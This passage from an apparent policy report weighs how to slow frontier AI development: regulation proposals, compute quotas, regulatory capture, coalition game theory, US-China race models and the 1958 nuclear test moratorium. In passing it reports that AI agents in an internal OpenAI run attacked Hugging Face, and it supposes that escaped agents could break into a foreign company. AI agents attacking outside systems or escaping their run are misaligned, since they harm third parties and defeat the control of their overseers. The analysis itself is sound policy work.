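5. The government would set capability thresholds, and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Assessments, testing and evaluators mainly make violations easier to detect, so a fine of any given size deters more. The power to block models and the capability thresholds are forms of permission, and the fourth principle is a waiting period. Amodei also wants to keep liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

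If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting 60 to 90 days to use it sets a lab back by 10 to 15 days. If the model doubles the speed, the setback is 30 to 45 days. The setback therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout that period, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In the model, the six-week postponement of pretraining causes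 a delay of only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Critics who want a full stop find all of this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly does not help much. Häggström assumes, optimistically and for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is still six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and six 90-day waits at most a year and a half. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose AI's benefits.

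### Four ways to pace US labs

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more drastic set of options in July 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. *How to pace the US frontier* starts with the simplest measure and works towards ones that are better but harder to carry out.

The first option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring labs to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. The second would lower that share to, for example, 70% and reserve 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for making models more capable.

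Safety research is hard to tell apart from other research, so under the second option labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety allocation. A lab that used the allocation to improve its products would do the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. This incentive simplifies enforcement, because inspectors need to check only whether the lab has published the work. But the requirement might lead labs to keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting at 5% and working out the exceptions before raising the share.

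The third option would let labs use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least a set time ago, perhaps nine months. The group recommends either this or the computing quotas. An age limit would have little effect unless AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that self-improvement will happen have less reason to object. The public would also use new models before labs used them to build their successors.

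The fourth option limits risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that chance below about 1% a month. The group calls this limit enormously high. If three companies each used their full allowance for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30%. The group proposes the limit because the risk from an unrestricted race is 75% in its purely illustrative example.

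In July the group considered the fourth option the ideal, if a government could do it well. But it thought the option could fail because labs would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use a vague judgment about risk to punish a company it disliked. A quota on computing power treats every lab alike and makes it easier to catch a bribed official who ignores a breach. By December, Lifland was recommending quotas over rules like Amodei's fifth principle, citing a newer post in which the group argued that this kind of risk-based pacing was not right for now. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, arguing that this is better than trusting companies to judge their own risks.

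### Which agent runs the rules would reach

These rules cover different kinds of run. The table shows how they apply to a mathematics demonstration like the Navier–Stokes run, a test of what an unreleased model can do, and a run that helps build the next model.

| Rule | Mathematics demonstration | Test of an unreleased model | Work on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | unclear | disputed | probably, if used in the EU |
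| California's law | catastrophic risks only | catastrophic risks only | catastrophic risks only |
| Amodei's risk assessments | if the model is new | if the model is new | if the model is new |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | no | no | yes |
| 70% and 25% quotas | yes | yes, unless published as safety research | yes |
| Nine-month rule | no | depends on exceptions | yes |

Several of the rules depend on a model's age or ability, so a lab could assess a model in January and use it in June, without a new assessment, for a run a hundred times larger than any it had tried before. The danger of an agent run also depends on how many agents there are, how long they work and what they can access, so a law aimed at these runs would need triggers based on those as well.

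Only the quotas limit all three kinds of run. If the Navier–Stokes run's share of OpenAI's computing power was close to the rough estimate of 4% of sales, a similar run would use most of the 5% left for research.

But quotas also encourage labs to find a customer for the run. The AI Futures Project expects that a lab might have another company use its models to generate training data and send the data back, so it would ban labs from buying such data or training on their customers' data. The ban would protect the limit on research but wouldn't make the runs safer. A 70% quota might even increase the danger to outsiders, because agents working for customers have access to real websites and accounts, which agents in a closed test are not supposed to have.

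### Do the labs want rules that suit them?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This accusation was behind David Sacks's dare, reported by Berkowitz, that OpenAI and Anthropic slow down without the government. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in startups, and the writer Cory Doctorow have raised the same concern, though their politics are very different. Doctorow has long argued that concentrated industries capture their regulators more easily, because a handful of companies can agree on what to ask for while hundreds cannot. His argument would apply to AI, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

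Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought such accusations. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring them would disrupt it less than its rivals. It is also investing with Accenture in evaluation, a business that such a law would expand. And the labs know more than any agency about what makes one model "significantly" more capable than another, which gives them influence over where the threshold is set.

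Sacks's challenge is a poor test because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down and a lab that wants to handicap its competitors will both refuse to slow down alone and ask for a law. The content of the proposal is better evidence. A company looking for protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. The proposed wait would also be hardest on the lab with the most capable model, which is often Anthropic. Both points make simple capture less likely, though the details of a bill could still favour the companies that helped to write it. Congress shows little sign of adopting the plan soon, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

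Some rules are easier to capture than others. A fixed wait or quota leaves the regulator little discretion, and outsiders can see any exceptions. Permits and risk assessments depend on judgment, so a friendly official can do much more for a lab unnoticed.

### When regulation does harm

Slower progress also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even a few months would lead to many preventable deaths. Patients and researchers could keep using existing models under the quotas, so these deaths would happen because better models arrived later. The number of deaths depends on how soon a new model leads to a treatment, which also takes laboratory work and clinical trials.

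A blunt rule on agent runs could suppress some of the most useful experiments, the large runs that reveal rare failures. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if labs could exploit them too easily.

If the danger is low enough, restraint can be a mistake even without these losses. Han and colleagues' "To regulate or not" found that regulation can do harm when risk is low, because it holds back innovation that would have benefited society. In the race game, for example, two unsafe companies expect 61.2 points each at *p* = 0.1, compared with 59 for two safe ones. A fine large enough to make them both act safely would lower their combined expected payoff by 4.4 points and give them nothing in return.

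That comparison counts only the companies. At the same risk, each unsafe company has a one-in-ten chance of a setback, so a race between two unsafe companies has 0.2 setbacks on average. If each setback also harms outsiders by more than 22 points, their expected loss is greater than the 4.4 points the companies gain. The fine is then worth imposing, even though both companies would be better off without it.

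## Labs and countries outside the agreement

A fine deters only companies that a government can force to pay it. A US law would not bind a lab in Beijing, and a voluntary agreement does not bind any lab that refuses to sign, even a nearby one. Outsiders can keep running experiments while the members hold back, and they still benefit from the safety that the members' restraint provides. An agreement therefore has to give labs a reason to join as well as penalize members that break it.

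### When a coalition is stable

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties, which have to enforce themselves because no world government can make countries stay in them. He found that a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than they would have done anyway, so stable coalitions tend to be small when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

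A simple model with five labs shows why. Each unit of restraint by any lab reduces the danger to all five, which is worth 1 to each. A lab that holds back by *q* units loses *q*²/2, so each unit adds a larger loss than the one before. A lab acting alone holds back by 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained by going further. The members of a coalition of *k* labs also count the benefit to each other, so each holds back by *k* units.

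| Labs in the coalition | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – |

A coalition of three labs is stable. If one member left, the other two would relax their restraint, and the lab that left would get 6.5, the same as it got as a member. A fourth lab would drop from 10.5 to 9 by joining. All five labs would be much better off in a full coalition than with no agreement, but any one of them could then get 16.5 instead of 12.5 by leaving.

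In this model the largest stable coalition has three members, however many players there are. Three members would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain from cooperation among 100 countries, but 45% among five labs. With only three labs, the coalition would include all of them. Barrett's result is therefore much less discouraging for a handful of leading labs than for a treaty among most of the world's countries.

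Labs differ from polluting countries in other ways too. A lab that stays outside can take the members' customers, so leaving is more tempting than the table suggests. But if one reckless lab is enough to cause a disaster, a partial coalition achieves little, while a complete one is easier to keep together because any lab that left would bring the danger back for itself as well. The labs would then be in something like a stag hunt.

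Members can also reserve some benefits for each other. In the example, a benefit worth 4 to each member would be enough to keep all five labs in the agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Labs could share security findings only with members, and governments could make membership a condition for buying advanced chips or selling to public agencies. Withholding benefits works only on outsiders that need what the members have.

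### How far a leader can slow down

Dario Amodei's plan for pacing ends with an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until then, he argues, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that China could otherwise "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. Amodei argued similarly in an earlier ChinaTalk interview that a country has to be ahead before it can risk being careful.

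The size of a leader's lead limits how long it can slow down before a follower catches up. If the leader drops to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month. A three-month lead would last six months at half speed and three months in a full pause.

A lag of three months is realistic, though the gap depends on what is measured. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag of China's top models at several months or more. These estimates compare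 released models, so they leave out any that US labs have not released.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down could give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If those levels were a year away at full speed, moving at half speed would add a year but use up twelve months of America's lead over China. By his own argument, a lead of three to seven months is too small for that, unless China slows down too or its progress depends on America's.

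According to Mowshowitz, Amodei was arguing by late November that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That fits the budget if the precautions are as mild as Anthropic's 14-day wait. In December, however, Amodei said he would support a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

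Others think the US lead is too small to allow any delay. Geoffrey Douglas, in *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), quotes Mark Zuckerberg's warning that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to US leadership. Bauschard objects that "lead" is undefined in all these arguments. One country could have the better model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. A few months' advantage on a benchmark matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

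### Followers that copy

The budget assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. *America First*, a blog post written soon after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, questions this. It points out that some of the people who fear being overtaken by China also say that Chinese labs progress by copying US models, for example through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on another model's outputs. If copying explains most of China's progress, a US slowdown would also slow China, even without a treaty.

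The effect on the budget depends on the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. Suppose that share slows down in step with the leader and the rest continues at full speed:

| Share of progress from copying | How long a three-month lead lasts at half speed | In a full pause |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
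| all | indefinitely | indefinitely |

At 75%, the leader in the example above could just take the extra year without being overtaken. Nobody knows the real share. *America First* calls its own argument speculation and notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that US labs now rely on. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because a follower that is three months behind still has three months of published work to copy after the leader slows down.

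Anthropic has a reason to stress copying, since it wants stricter controls on Chinese access to US technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a policy paper in which the company attributes the small gap between US and Chinese AI partly to copying and partly to smuggled chips and rented US computing power. The paper also cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

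That gap in hardware matters more for agent runs than for single answers. A run with 10,000 agents needs a lot of computing power even if the model is free to download. The US lead in very large runs may therefore be longer than its lead in models, although Chinese labs can narrow it by renting computers abroad. Small runs are harder to contain, because once a capable open-weight model is released, a university or a criminal group can run a few agents for months, and labs cannot recall the model even if they all agree to.

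Not all American labs would want to prevent this. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not join them, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban.

If followers depend on copying, a leader could protect its lead by delaying releases while continuing its research internally. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but do nothing to prevent accidents in internal tests, like the attack on Hugging Face.

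### Three accounts of a race between states

Whether China would join an agreement or exploit it depends on what kind of race the two countries are in. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops the bleakest of three accounts of that race, using a model he first presented in December 2025. The model has a "suicide region" in which players deploy AGI even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off.

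The argument depends on second place being nearly worthless and on a disaster harming every country equally. Suppose that controlling AGI is worth 10, and that deploying it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 50 for each country. The country that deploys first expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. The country that comes second expects −15, because it faces the same disaster with no chance of controlling AGI. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave each with 0, but each would rather be first than second.

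A worse disaster does not make racing less tempting. If the damage were 500 instead of 50, the two figures would be −143 and −150, and being first would still be better by 7. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A larger disaster even widens the suicide region, because racing loses on balance in more cases but is just as tempting.

Tan's remedies change the difference between first and second place. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half the prize, neither would have any reason to hurry. Or a country or company that deployed unsafely could be liable for twice the damage done to a single player, since there are two players to compensate. But it is unclear who could collect these damages from a nuclear power, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to collect them.

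The weak point in Tan's argument is its assumption that the rival will accelerate. A country that is sure its rival will deploy has to compare −8 with −15. If the rival would hold back as long as the country did too, the comparison is between −8 and 0, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan acknowledges that his model differs in this way from a cooperative model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which describes the choice before a race begins rather than during it. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face led two labs to pause some training, which counts slightly against this prediction, but the labs are companies rather than states and the pauses were short.

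Roussel and colleagues let the answer vary. In their model, a country can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its AI completely safe. The result depends on how far ahead one country is, how much winning is worth compared with losing, how uncertain both are that superintelligence is possible, and *C*, the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. This produces four "worlds":

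- In *safe harmony*, both countries pause whatever the other does.
- In *preemption*, both race.
- In *trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In a simplified case, two countries are equal, the winner gets everything, and a country racing alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad a country thinks losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 2.3, so above that level a country that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. If its rival is certain to race, it should race too, however large *C* is, because the disaster term cancels out as it does in Tan's model.

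The threshold for *C* depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk. At 5%, it would rise from 2.3 to 9. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence concerns scientists and the public rather than the leaders who would decide. In September, according to Douglas, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising things that would not happen.

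Amodei fears subversion, in which the United States is careful and China races past it. Judging by the model, this outcome arises only when the leader fears disaster enough to stop alone and the laggard does not. Countries that are almost level are more likely to end up in preemption, where cutting corners is most likely to decide the winner.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the most hopeful case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. A country races because it believes the technology would give it decisive military power, but if that is true, its rival has a strong reason to stop it, by war if necessary. A system that powerful would also be very hard to control, and even if its makers did control it, they could use it to escape democratic limits at home. Each country should therefore prefer that neither builds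 it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt).

Their argument depends on governments seeing these dangers and knowing that their rivals see them too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this may regard restraint as too risky even in a stag hunt. The argument also works better for superintelligence than for the steps toward it. An agent run that makes next year's model slightly better gives a country an advantage without an obvious risk of war, so two countries could reach the dangerous stage through many steps that each seemed worthwhile.

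All three accounts agree that a country should race if its rival is certain to, at least when the two are evenly matched. They disagree about whether the rival's choice is already fixed. A better estimate of the danger would therefore do less to resolve the disagreement than evidence that China would stop if the United States did.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to deter a race that doesn't depend on trust. They argue that states could threaten to sabotage any projects that seemed about to give their owners overwhelming power, and that the major powers are already able to sabotage them. Cyberattacks would come first, and physical attacks on data centres might follow. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

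In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing alone was worth 4 and joint restraint 3. If sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff to 1, a one-in-three chance of successful sabotage would remove the temptation to race. This threat does not depend on goodwill or a signed agreement between the two sides.

To stop a rival's AI project by attacking it, a government has to know when the project has gone too far, which is difficult without an agreed limit or a way to see what the labs are doing. A lab can also copy a model to several sites, so an attack might only delay the project. Mistakes would also be far more dangerous than they are between companies. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a mathematics problem after misunderstanding a rumour about a rival, but a government that misunderstood a rumour about a large agent run might attack a nuclear power.

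Bauschard raises a related concern about large leads, citing a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to AGI. Amodei wants tighter export controls to increase America's lead and give it more time to be careful, but that lead could also persuade China that it has little time left to act.

### Where diplomacy stands

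The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit anything that labs do. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account of the meeting, said that AI should remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

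The incident channel is probably the most useful of these steps so far. It gives each side a chance to explain an accident before the other responds, so a false alarm is less likely to end restraint. If escaped agents from a US lab broke into a Chinese company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the break-in was deliberate. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

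Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the most important outsiders would at least take part in the discussions. Barrett's result suggests that so many countries will sign a compact most readily if it demands little. Such a compact could still set incident-reporting standards for a smaller group to build on later.

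According to Douglas, Amodei thinks an international agreement should be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A ban on testing agents' hacking skills outside a sealed network might be narrow enough, because neither country would gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Each would also be safer if the other complied.

### How the American calls look from China

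Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is a sceptical Chinese response to Anthropic's June statement. It questions the statement's timing, so close to Anthropic's share filing, and notes that Anthropic released two advanced models five days later. It also argues that a pause would protect the leading companies from newcomers, and would be even harder to verify now that several US labs work on classified military networks.

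Their harshest criticism concerns Anthropic's work for the US government. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed six engineers at the National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. To Beijing, a lab that does this while asking the world to pause can look like part of the American side rather than a neutral advocate for safety.

These are the views of one university's researchers, and the Chinese government's statements after the November talks were friendlier. But the proposed terms give some grounds for the objection about motives. A freeze at today's levels would leave China a few months behind indefinitely, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips even while negotiating. An outsider joins a coalition only if it gains by joining, and under this offer China would accept second place and fewer chips in return for safety.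 *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

However, China may have less reason to insist on matching the frontier. Brookings describes national programmes that focus on using AI in manufacturing, health care and government services. A country that expects to gain mostly from applying existing models would lose less from a limit on the largest experiments, especially if the agreement did not restrict ordinary uses.

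### The nuclear testing moratorium

Rival powers have held back from experiments before. On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, began talks in Geneva on a test ban. The Americans and British stopped testing that day, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in the first days of November. No treaty bound them, yet none of the three exploded another nuclear weapon for almost three years.

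The moratorium had only three members, and explosions in the atmosphere left radioactive traces that other countries could detect. A pause in agent runs would lack these advantages. Even so, the powers could not agree on how to inspect suspected underground explosions, which were easy to confuse with earthquakes. It was also unclear what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists carried out dozens of safety experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and their government decided that these did not break its promise.

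Commitment to the nuclear test moratorium weakened before any participant resumed testing. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union complained that an American ally was testing while it held back. Relations got worse after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

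On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviets had been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

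Other countries detected the first Soviet explosion almost at once, but the Soviet Union had already gained its advantage through preparations that nobody had agreed to inspect. A lab could similarly use a pause to build software for its agents and reserve computing power, then start a very large run on the day it withdrew.

President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. The following year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which they still could not agree how to inspect, and France and China did not join it.
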